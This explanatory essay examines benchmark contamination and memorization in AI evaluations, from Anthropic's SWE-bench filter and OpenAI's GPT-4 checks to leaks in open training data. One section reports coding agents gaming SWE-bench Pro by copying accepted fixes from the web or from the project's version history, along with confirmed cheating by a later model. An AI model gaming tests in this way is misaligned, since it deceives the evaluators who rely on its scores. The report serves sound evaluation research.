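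SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes that affect several files. All three use public projects, and later copies of those projects normally contain the fixes.

### Anthropic's filter

These are the scores that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in percent, with the lead in points:

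| Benchmark | Tasks in the memorization analysis | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3 | 77.8 | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8 | 53.4 | 24.4 |

Anthropic had tried to remove benchmark material from the training data, but it still saw some signs of memorization on all three benchmarks. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. Such a case is hard for any filter to classify, because the patch looks memorized but the model might well have passed without the recall.

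The filter relies mainly on a Claude-based judge, which compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability of memorization, from 0 to 1. Signs of memorization include code that matches word for word when other approaches were possible, and distinctive comments that match the original ones. The judge is instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler rule also flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.

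Those instructions are necessary because exact matches are fairly common. The SWE-bench team (2025) removed the comments from the patches in every submission to its leaderboard and checked whether they contained the gold patch verbatim. On Verified, the average submission's patches did so for 6.7% of tasks (about 34 of 500), and the highest rate was 13%. Some fixes are so short that two programmers could easily write the same one. A matching comment is better evidence of memorization, since nothing in the task requires a particular wording.

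Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (One sentence in the card has Sonnet 4.5 instead.) If either detector flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task for all of them. It then recalculated the scores at every threshold of the judge's estimate. At its reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview kept a large lead across the whole range, although the curves became unstable when fewer than about 30 tasks remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

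### Sorting tasks by the answers

The matching rules for GPT-3 and Llama sort questions by their overlap with the training data, which doesn't depend on how the model answers. Anthropic's filter sorts them by the model's answers, which has the advantage that it's meant to detect memorization the model used. It doesn't count a leaked fix that the model didn't memorize, and it can catch a memorized fix that a search of the training data missed.

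The disadvantage is that a task's label now depends on whether the models solved it. A patch that fails the tests is unlikely to look much like the gold patch, so the flagged tasks will mostly be ones that at least one model solved. Removing a task that only Mythos Preview solved reduces its lead, while removing one that both models solved increases the lead slightly, because the same number of extra solutions is divided by fewer tasks.

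Anthropic describes its filter as conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes tasks that the older models may have memorized. But removing those tasks seems to have the opposite effect on the lead over Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 recalled a fix, it probably solved the task, and removing a task it solved can only help Mythos Preview in the comparison.

The 3.5 points are also small partly because the filter removed few tasks. If f is the share of tasks removed, then

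narrowing of the lead = f × (lead on flagged tasks − lead on the other tasks)

A narrowing of 3.5 points means that the lead was about 23 points larger on the flagged tasks than on the rest if the filter removed 15% of the benchmark, and about 44 points larger if it removed 8%. Anthropic also noticed that as it relaxed the filter and flagged tasks returned, Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly level while the older models' scores fell. Anthropic thought this was consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve on their own. So even on Anthropic's reading, memorization may have contributed to the lead, though it's unknown how much.

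### Recall that leaves no trace

A model can benefit from having seen a fix without reproducing its text. OpenAI found an example in a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 noted that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django. Knowing that name could decide whether the patch passes, but the rest of the code might look nothing like the gold patch, so a judge that compares patches could easily give it a low memorization score.

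For example, suppose that out of 500 tasks, both models solve 400, Mythos Preview alone solves another 65, and neither solves the remaining 35. Mythos Preview's lead is 13 points, about the same as on Verified. Suppose also that it solved 45 of its 65 extra tasks only by recalling something about the fix, and that the judge flags 20 of these 45, along with 40 tasks that both models solved. The filter then removes 60 tasks, or 12%, and the lead on the remaining 440 is 10.2 points.

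That looks much like Anthropic's result, since a similar share of tasks is removed and the lead narrows by 2.8 points. Mythos Preview's score also stays nearly level when the flagged tasks are added back, while the older model's falls. But without any recall, Mythos Preview would have solved 420 tasks, and its lead would have been only 4 points.

Changing the threshold doesn't help with the 25 tasks that the judge missed. If the judge detects nothing unusual in those patches, it gives them the same range of scores as solutions that weren't memorized, and a stricter threshold removes both at the same rate. We would therefore expect a stable lead across thresholds if there was no memorization, but also if the judge can't detect the memorization that matters.

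The sweep does rule out two simpler explanations for Mythos Preview's lead: that Anthropic chose a convenient cutoff, and that the lead comes only from the tasks that look most suspicious. At stricter thresholds, the remaining tasks are those where no model's patch looked much like the gold patch, and Mythos Preview was still well ahead on them. A patch that passes the tests without closely resembling the gold patch is fairly good evidence that the model didn't just copy the answer.

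For memorization to explain the whole lead, the judge would also have had to miss it in many tasks. On Verified, at least 9.6 points of the lead remained after filtering at 0.7, which is about 41 to 44 tasks, depending on how many the filter removed. On Pro, at least 20.9 points remained, or roughly 130 tasks. It seems unlikely that the judge missed memorization in all of these, especially on Pro, so Anthropic is probably right that memorization is not the *main* reason for the improvement. The analysis is much less useful for estimating what Mythos Preview would have scored without contamination. That would require the judge's error rates, which Anthropic doesn't give, though it acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect.

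The comparison also doesn't account for generalization within the benchmark. Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and a model that has learned many of Django's fixes may have picked up habits that help with other Django tasks. Its patches for those tasks would be original, and the judge would be right not to flag them.

### A simulation of the wrong filter

kmdupr33 challenged the analysis with *anthropic-error*, a short program that recreates Anthropic's figure with invented data. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 solves 80% of 500 tasks, and each task gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. Mythos Preview gets the same results and scores, except that it also solves about half of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. On those tasks, the program raises Mythos Preview's memorization score by 0.1 to 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9. The whole 10-point lead therefore comes from solutions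 that look more suspicious, and a good filter should remove it.

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 hardly changes, because the program filters each model's results by that model's own memorization scores. After the program removes Mythos Preview's suspicious solutions, it calculates that model's score over fewer tasks. Opus 4.6 failed those same tasks, but its memorization scores for them are lower, so many of the failures still count against it.

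Anthropic's filter removes a flagged task for every model. The caption of its figure is ambiguous about this, but the main text is clear. With that rule, the same invented data give a very different result. These are the average leads, in points, that follow from the program's settings:

| Threshold | Each model filtered by its own scores | Flagged tasks removed for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
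| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 | 8.9 | 0 |

So the simulation shows a real flaw in a method that Anthropic didn't use. With Anthropic's method, a lead made up of visibly memorized solutions would have shrunk and then disappeared as the filter became stricter. But if kmdupr33 had left the memorization scores of the extra solutions unchanged, as though the solutions showed no signs of recall, the lead would have stayed at 10 points under either filter.

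### Gains on private benchmarks

The best evidence against hidden recall would be a similar improvement on tasks that can't have leaked. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also improved on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. These act as a control, since remembering a public fix doesn't help with a private task.

However, Anthropic's discussion of contamination doesn't name these benchmarks or give their sizes or scores. A 20-point gain on several hundred private tasks would be strong evidence that most of the improvement is real. A 3-point gain would also be consistent with the public results, but the public gain could still be heavily inflated. Without the numbers, the private tests support only the claim that some of the improvement is real.

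### New variants for CharXiv, no score for MMMU-Pro

According to the same card, Anthropic also removed training samples whose images matched test images by perceptual hash, a fingerprint based on how an image looks. For CharXiv, a chart-reading test, it searched the full pretraining data for questions with distinctive answers and found the text of most of the question-and-answer pairs, even though the images had been filtered thoroughly.

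Because most of one benchmark had leaked, its clean subset would have been small and perhaps unusual. Anthropic instead rewrote 100 items by hand, changing the correct answer but keeping the difficulty about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had memorized the original answer would get the new version wrong. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

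This is good evidence against simple answer recall, and a more direct test than the SWE-bench filter. But 100 items are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points for a model that gets about 86% right. All three models also scored higher on the new questions, which is a little suspicious. The new questions may have been slightly easier, perhaps because the writers cleared up ambiguities in the old ones, and that would hide some inflation in the old scores. And when a rewritten question uses the same chart, it can't reveal any benefit from having seen the chart before.

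The same test wouldn't have worked on MMMU-Pro, because Anthropic found that only a limited number of its questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty. Most of these involved charts and figures, which make up a small part of the benchmark, so testing them alone would have given biased results. Since Anthropic couldn't estimate the effect of the leaked images, it was reasonable to leave out the score.

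### OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had made a similar decision two months earlier. In February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were flawed tests and contamination, which together make a high score hard to interpret.

OpenAI first examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

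OpenAI considers the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The `edit_only` example suggests that it did so by recalling the real fixes, which include the details that the hidden tests check.

This makes Mythos Preview's 93.9% look odd. It failed about 30 of the 500 tasks in an average run, so even if all of those were flawed, it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. Some of this could be skill, since a strong model may guess a missing name from a project's conventions. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. But it is natural to suspect hidden recall. Anthropic's filter removed between 40 and 75 tasks from Verified at the reference threshold, and these may or may not include most of the flawed ones. A separate score for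 the 82 tasks, before and after filtering, would be informative.

OpenAI also tested whether models from three companies could recall the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall the task. One AI judge rated the answers for signs of contamination, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes.

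The published examples vary in strength. Given only the identifier of a task about validating usernames, Gemini 3 Flash produced the gold patch with the right file, line numbers and pattern, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized the fix. GPT-5.2 got a hint about a missing username and recalled the exact condition the fix added, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned.

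Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in every earlier copy of the project. GPT-5's question had also already described what the fix did. The quote therefore shows that Opus 4.5 had memorized part of Astropy, but it is weaker evidence that the model had memorized the solution.

OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Its test also measures what a model can recall when prompted, while Anthropic's judge looks for memorized material that the model used. After 15 turns of prompting, a model may recite a fix that it would never have thought of while solving the task. The judge misses memorized material that the model used without copying.

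Anthropic cited OpenAI's findings in April but kept reporting Verified, using the filter as a safeguard. That is defensible for comparing two Claude models, because the filter gives some idea of how much recall might have affected the lead. But OpenAI's decision seems better for judging how well a model will do on new software.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its search had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model could produce a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

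### Looking up the answer during the test

Coding agents can also find a known fix during the test. They usually work in a copy of the project and can run commands. If they have internet access, they can look up the fix on GitHub. Even if they don't, they may find it in the project's version history, which can contain later changes. Filtering the training data can't catch this, because the model doesn't need to have seen the fix before the test.

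*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, measured how often this happened. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the version history for the future change. Overall, in 63% of the successful solutions, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

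One agent seems to have started searching because of an accident in the setup. It tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the test machine had a newer version in which the bug was already fixed. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards finding that solution.

Jain then repeated the tests with the old version history hidden and internet access limited to downloading software packages. These are the scores on SWE-bench Pro, in percent, with the change in points:

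| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 |

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The newer models were apparently much better at finding answers, which accounted for part of their lead over older models in the open environment.

An agent that retrieves a fix may not have needed it. Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix and succeeded in about 55% of its attempts (63% of 87.1%), but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. If the whole drop came from those tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve about three quarters of them without the retrieved fix. The sealed environment may also have blocked some legitimate help, such as online documentation.

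Cursor sells a competing model, but that model had the largest drop, so the study doesn't look especially self-serving. But its figures probably don't apply to everyone's tests. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which is closer to Cursor's sealed score than to its open one. The SWE-bench team has also removed future changes from the version history in its official test environments, and Cursor was using older copies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions in the research group's own tests, which block network access and delete all history after the original request.

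Because Anthropic's judge reads the model's output, it would probably also flag a fix that an agent had copied from the web, since the patch would closely match the gold patch. The judge would label the match as memorization, but the filter would still remove the task from the comparison. Mythos Preview probably wasn't looking up fixes on anything like the scale that Cursor observed, or the filter would have removed far more than 15% of the tasks.

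### What later system cards report

Anthropic used a memorization filter again for Claude Opus 4.7 and announced that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held after excluding the flagged tasks. The blogger ddxgz objected that Anthropic had published the unfiltered SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3%, but not the list of flagged tasks or the score without them. ddxgz also pointed out that OpenAI had raised the problem of memorization when it released GPT-5.5, but hadn't disclosed whether GPT-5.5 itself showed signs of it.

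The June 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and has even less detail. Anthropic reported 95% and 95.5% on Verified and referred readers to the Mythos Preview card for the memorization screening. That card explains the method, but its figures are for an older model. In April, Anthropic had said SWE-bench Pro had no public leakage of the correct solutions. In June, it changed this to "reduced" leakage.

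Recall still seems to matter in these newer models. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that required secure code and confirmed cheating on 38 of them, the most since it had tightened its instructions against cheating. It attributed almost all of these to the model recalling fixes from training, which prompt instructions can't prevent. This 19% rate is a reason to repeat the screening for each new model, though it can't be compared directly with the 8% to 15% that Anthropic removed, because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different.

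By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports scores for SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal (a version with images), but its SWE-bench section doesn't mention a memorization filter. The card lists the previous generation at 86.6% on Multilingual, 5.6 points below the 92.2% that the June card gave for Mythos 5. That difference is larger than any change the April filter made to Mythos Preview's lead at the reference threshold. The card refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 card for details of how Anthropic evaluated earlier models.

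The September card also includes DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. New tasks have no fixes that were public before the test existed, though copies of the solutions may circulate later. New tasks can still be graded unfairly, however. When Anthropic reviewed the failures, it found that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests were written around a single reference solution and rejected equally valid answers.

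## GPT-4 and open models: what an outsider needs to repeat the analysis

Readers usually have to take a developer's clean-subset score on trust. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a contamination check and lists the results for several dozen exams, which is more than many developers publish, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check.

### Three random strings per question

OpenAI first removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the pretraining data. It then picked three random 50-character substrings from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter. A question counted as contaminated if any of its substrings occurred in a training document.

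With this method, the label can depend on luck. The Kaitchup's newsletter article *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out that one bar exam question may contain 1,500 different 50-character strings. If a web page quotes 200 characters of such a question, 151 of the 1,500 strings match, and there is a 27% chance that at least one of three random picks is among them. If 100 questions overlap with the web in this way, the check flags about 27 of them. A second run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) also flags about 27, but only about 7 questions are on both lists. Luck matters much less for a question that a website has copied in full, since any string from it will match.

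OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in wording could hide a match and that some matches would be false. It searched for the questions without their answers, so the results don't show whether a question had leaked with its answer. OpenAI didn't check the post-training data, because that dataset was much smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question. This is a gap, since leaks late in training tend to have the largest effect.

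AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, another newsletter article, called the method "superficial and sloppy". But other developers' methods were hardly better at finding reworded questions. GPT-4's rule removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, more than any other single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried.

### The lower of two scores

For each exam, OpenAI calculated GPT-4's score on all questions and on the unflagged ones, and used the lower score as its main result. This is a sensible precaution, but the lower score can still be too high.

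The LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, is an example. The check flagged 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 25 of those right (64%) and 51 of the other 61 (84%), for 76% overall. Because the full-exam score was lower, OpenAI reported that one, a scaled score of 163 instead of 169. Having seen the questions is unlikely to have made GPT-4 so much worse at them, so the flagged questions were probably harder. If GPT-4 would have got only half of them right without contamination, its overall score would have been about 70%, and both of the scores that OpenAI compared would be too high.

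For three exams, OpenAI could report only the full score, with no clean score to compare it to. The check flagged the entire writing section of the GRE (a test for graduate school applicants), 92% of AP English Literature and 79% of AP English Language.

Across the exam sections, the clean score was higher than the full score about as often as it was lower, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had not substantively affected the overall results. But chance and differences in question difficulty could also move scores in both directions. Many sections had fewer than 100 questions, so an inflation of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

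The "degradation" column in the detailed table gives the relative change from the full score to the clean score, but according to the caption it shows the clean score minus the contaminated score. For the LSAT, the full score is 76 and the clean score is 83.6, so the column gives 10%, while the difference described in the caption is almost 20 points. Readers can spot this error only because OpenAI also listed the underlying scores.

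OpenAI published less about the standard benchmarks, giving clean-subset scores for only two of them, HumanEval and DROP. On HumanEval, the check flagged 25% of the problems, and GPT-4's score fell from 67.0% to 65.6% without them. For MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande, OpenAI gave only estimates of the contaminated share, which ranged from about 0.6% to 3.4% and were based on 1,000 random questions from each benchmark.

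OpenAI also disclosed that it had added part of the official training sets of GSM8K and MATH to GPT-4's pretraining data. It advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between one achieved without special preparation and one achieved with full benchmark-specific training. This disclosure was useful because a search for leaked test questions can't reveal training on the official training sets.

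### What a second team would need

| Needed to repeat the check | What OpenAI published for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| The training data, or a way to search it | A general description: public data, such as internet text, and licensed data |
| The matching code and random seed | A description of the rule in words |
| The test indices | The share of each exam that was flagged |
| The result for each question | Average scores for each exam section |

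A second team would also need the same model. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice questions on a version of GPT-4 from 1 March 2023, the free-response questions on an unfinished version from 23 February, and a biology olympiad on one from the previous December. It ran the standard benchmarks on the base model, while the public used a version with post-training.

Repeating a benchmark score is much easier than repeating a contamination analysis. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond independently and found that most of its results closely matched developers' own scores. This is good evidence that developers report their scores accurately, but it can't be used to detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will give the same answers when Epoch AI tests it.

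Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed how developers deal with contamination and found that outsiders typically can't reproduce a post-hoc analysis, because developers release neither the training data nor the test indices. They cited reports from Google, OpenAI and Meta as examples. They call the typical developer "honest-but-negligent", meaning one who doesn't deliberately train on benchmarks but does too little to prevent contamination. They argue that even honest developers' scores are very hard to compare.

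### Two developers, two different tests

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Two identical models each get 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, or 60% overall, and neither has gained anything from contamination. The first developer's search flags 200 easy and 100 hard questions. The second developer has different training data, and its search flags 100 easy and 200 hard ones. Each then reports a score on 700 clean questions:

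- First model: 300 easy and 400 hard questions remain, and it gets 240 + 160 = 400 right, or 57.1%.
- Second model: 400 easy and 300 hard questions remain, and it gets 320 + 120 = 440 right, or 62.9%.

The second model seems to be almost 6 points better, although the two are identical. If both developers had published their test indices, anyone could have scored both models on the questions that neither search flagged, of which there are at least 400. That would make the comparison fair in difficulty, but it wouldn't correct for leaked questions that both searches missed or for gains from practice.

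Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's contamination check flagged 93% of DROP for GPT-3 and about 21% for GPT-4. Both the matching rule and the training data had changed, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

### A survey of 30 developers

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined the main models of 30 developers. A developer passed if it had released its training data, or if it had published overlap figures for the benchmarks it reported and clearly described how it measured the overlap. The team asked the developers that failed to provide more information by 1 September 2024.

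Nine of the 30 developers passed, three of them only after the team contacted them. Four had released their training data (EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Together AI and the BigCode project). The other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and the company Writer) had published an analysis or described how they filtered their data. The remaining 21 failed, according to the paper's table, although its text gives the number as 23. Google failed because it gave too few details about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

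The survey's standard was low, since it didn't assess whether a method was good or repeatable. GPT-4 met it even though OpenAI hadn't released the test indices, the code or the seed. If the survey had required reproducibility, only the four developers with open training data would clearly have qualified.

The results are also more than two years old, and some developers that failed have since published much more. Anthropic failed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but later described its memorization filter for Mythos Preview. NVIDIA failed with Nemotron-4 but later reported the error rates of the AI judge it used to clean data for Nemotron 3.5. These disclosures would probably pass for at least some benchmarks, but neither would let an outsider repeat the whole analysis.

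Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to use a common procedure with shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had little incentive to take part. The team then settled for asking developers to publish figures using whatever method they preferred.

A common script could still have flagged questions that had not leaked. The team searched the Pile, a public training corpus, and found many such false matches. One was the stock LSAT phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". Without spaces it is 58 characters long, enough to contain one of the three random strings that GPT-4's rule checks. If one did fall inside the phrase, the rule could flag a brand-new LSAT question. Only OpenAI can check whether this affected any of its 39 flagged questions.

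### What outsiders found in open training data

Outsiders can find contamination themselves when they have the training data, as they did with Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues were searching that model's data for semantic duplicates when they came across exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles, with solutions, in the reinforcement learning data. The copies covered at least 49.5% of the test set and at least 70% of the puzzles on grids of 4 × 4 or larger. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and has since fixed the error.

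Outsiders could roughly estimate the effect of the copied puzzles because the Allen Institute had also published scores for each training stage. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference training data, so they attributed the first rise to better reasoning and most of the last 4.5 points to the copied puzzles. The second attribution is less certain, since reinforcement learning on other problems could also have improved the model's reasoning. Anyone can investigate further because the model and its data are public.

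A similar discovery followed in July 2026 with Soofi S, an open German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium. One of its published training datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded questions from the official training sets of 25 benchmarks. People who looked through it also found reworded questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German. The consortium confirmed this and revised its report, according to a 24 July update to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

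GPQA leaked into the training data because of a misleading label, according to the revised report by Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. All of GPQA's questions are test questions, but on Hugging Face they carry the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by label. Three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, leaked in the same way. The consortium had not reported scores on those three, but disclosed the leaks so that nobody would misinterpret other people's results.

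Nothing had looked wrong during training. The score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the stage that included the leaked questions. Other scores rose by similar amounts, such as 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science questions in MMLU. Droste and colleagues concluded that slow inflation of this kind looks just like real improvement. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and even a sudden jump of a few points could have passed for noise. The consortium has no version of the model trained without the leaked questions, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point rise came from them.

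The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and published a corrected dataset. It now checks each dataset against a list of permitted training sets, which should prevent the same mistake. It also searches the final training data for n-grams from its test suite, but that search might well have missed the reworded GPQA questions.

The rest of QA-base is legitimate practice material, but it may have left Soofi S better prepared than its rivals for some benchmarks. Withdrawing the GPQA scores doesn't remove that possible advantage.

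### Openness attracts criticism

Closed developers make similar mistakes. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. That was the right decision, but outsiders know about the mistake only because OpenAI disclosed it.

Spiesberger and colleagues worry about this imbalance. They could find the contamination in Olmo 3 only because its developers were unusually open, and they warn readers not to assume that Olmo is more contaminated than other models. That assumption would give developers a reason to keep their data secret. A closed developer with the same ZebraLogic puzzles in its training data would probably have received no criticism.

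Openness also benefits developers. Outsiders found the error in QA-base for free soon after the release, and the correction helps anyone else who wants to train on the dataset. But these benefits may matter little to a company that is selling a model on its benchmark scores. The fairest conclusion about a closed model with no reported contamination is that its contamination is unknown.

### Checking a model without its training data

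Outsiders can also test the model itself, and Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to do so. The first gives the model a benchmark's name and the beginning of a question, then checks whether it completes the question word for word. The second looks at the words in a question to which the model assigns the lowest probability, since a model that was trained on the text should assign very low probability to few of them. The third checks whether the model has learned the order in which the benchmark lists its questions.

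A positive result can be convincing, since a model that reproduces a long, distinctive test question was almost certainly trained on it. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because training on a question can raise a model's score even if the model can't reproduce the question, and some of the methods work only if the question occurred often enough in the training data. A developer can also train a model not to reveal its training data.

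Rewording the questions before training makes detection even harder. When Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on benchmark questions that GPT-4 had rephrased, benchmark performance rose by up to 15%, and the detection methods they tested did no better than random guessing. Synthetic training data can also include rephrased questions by accident, as QA-base did.

These checks are not reliable enough to settle a dispute about a particular model. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), 199 of 335 checks (59%) were correct.

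Another approach is to change the test questions and see whether the score falls. Faults in the testing software can spoil this comparison without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five ways this can happen, all from one case study. The researchers introduced one of the faults while repairing another. None of the study's ten results was solid enough to count as confirmed. The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes an audit for use in governance also publish a history of the errors found in it.

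Comparing old and new questions is simpler. Zhang and colleagues mention a test where GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorized the older problems. They seem to be mistaken, though, in presenting this as evidence against a state-of-the-art Codeforces result from OpenAI. The GPT-4 report gives the model a Codeforces rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of human competitors, based on 10 recent contests with no flagged problems, so the published rating doesn't appear to be inflated.

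Outsiders who lack the training data can sometimes estimate how much a benchmark score is inflated, as ConStat does with a second benchmark. But these checks don't reveal which questions a developer removed, so outsiders can't use them to confirm or correct the developer's clean-subset score.

### Publishing part of the evidence

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4's training data. Both are plausible, since a good dataset is expensive to build and could help others train powerful models. Licences can also limit disclosure. Even the Soofi consortium, which wants outsiders to be able to audit every stage of training, gives only aggregate statistics for the sources it licensed commercially. These are reasons to withhold the text of a corpus, but developers can disclose less than the full text in several ways.

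A developer could let an independent auditor search the data under a confidentiality agreement. In 2023, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with third parties. Searching by meaning as well as by wording would be the most thorough check, but it would take a lot of computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors just to convert their text into embeddings, and that text included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The public would still have to trust the auditor, so the auditor should at least publish its code and the test indices.

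A developer could also offer a search service that doesn't reveal whole documents. Infini-gram mini already makes very large open corpora searchable. With a similar service for a closed corpus, outsiders could choose their own match length and wouldn't depend on the developer's random seed. But if users could check whether any string occurred in the data, without limit, they could reconstruct a document by guessing each next word. The developer could prevent this by accepting only questions from known benchmarks and limiting the number of searches.

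Exact search has limits even when the training data are open. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, tried OlmoTrace, which searches Olmo's training data for phrases from the model's answers. Olmo had made false claims about his career, and none of the documents OlmoTrace highlighted seemed relevant. An exact-search service for benchmark questions would also miss most paraphrases.

A standard form would make disclosures easier to compare. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) offers one, with free templates and a program that checks whether a disclosure follows the format. The program presumably can't verify the answers, but it would make omissions obvious.

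The easiest improvement would be to publish the test indices. With this list of question numbers, outsiders could compare models on the same questions and check whether the flagged ones were harder, though the list wouldn't help them find leaked questions that the search had missed. For GPT-4's LSAT result, 39 question numbers would be enough to start, since researchers could look up how often human test-takers got those questions right, if the test's organizers provide the figures. Competition and safety are weak reasons to withhold the list, because it reveals very little about how a developer built its dataset. It might show that the developer had trained on a particular textbook, which could matter in a copyright dispute, but readers may already suspect this from the published share of flagged questions.
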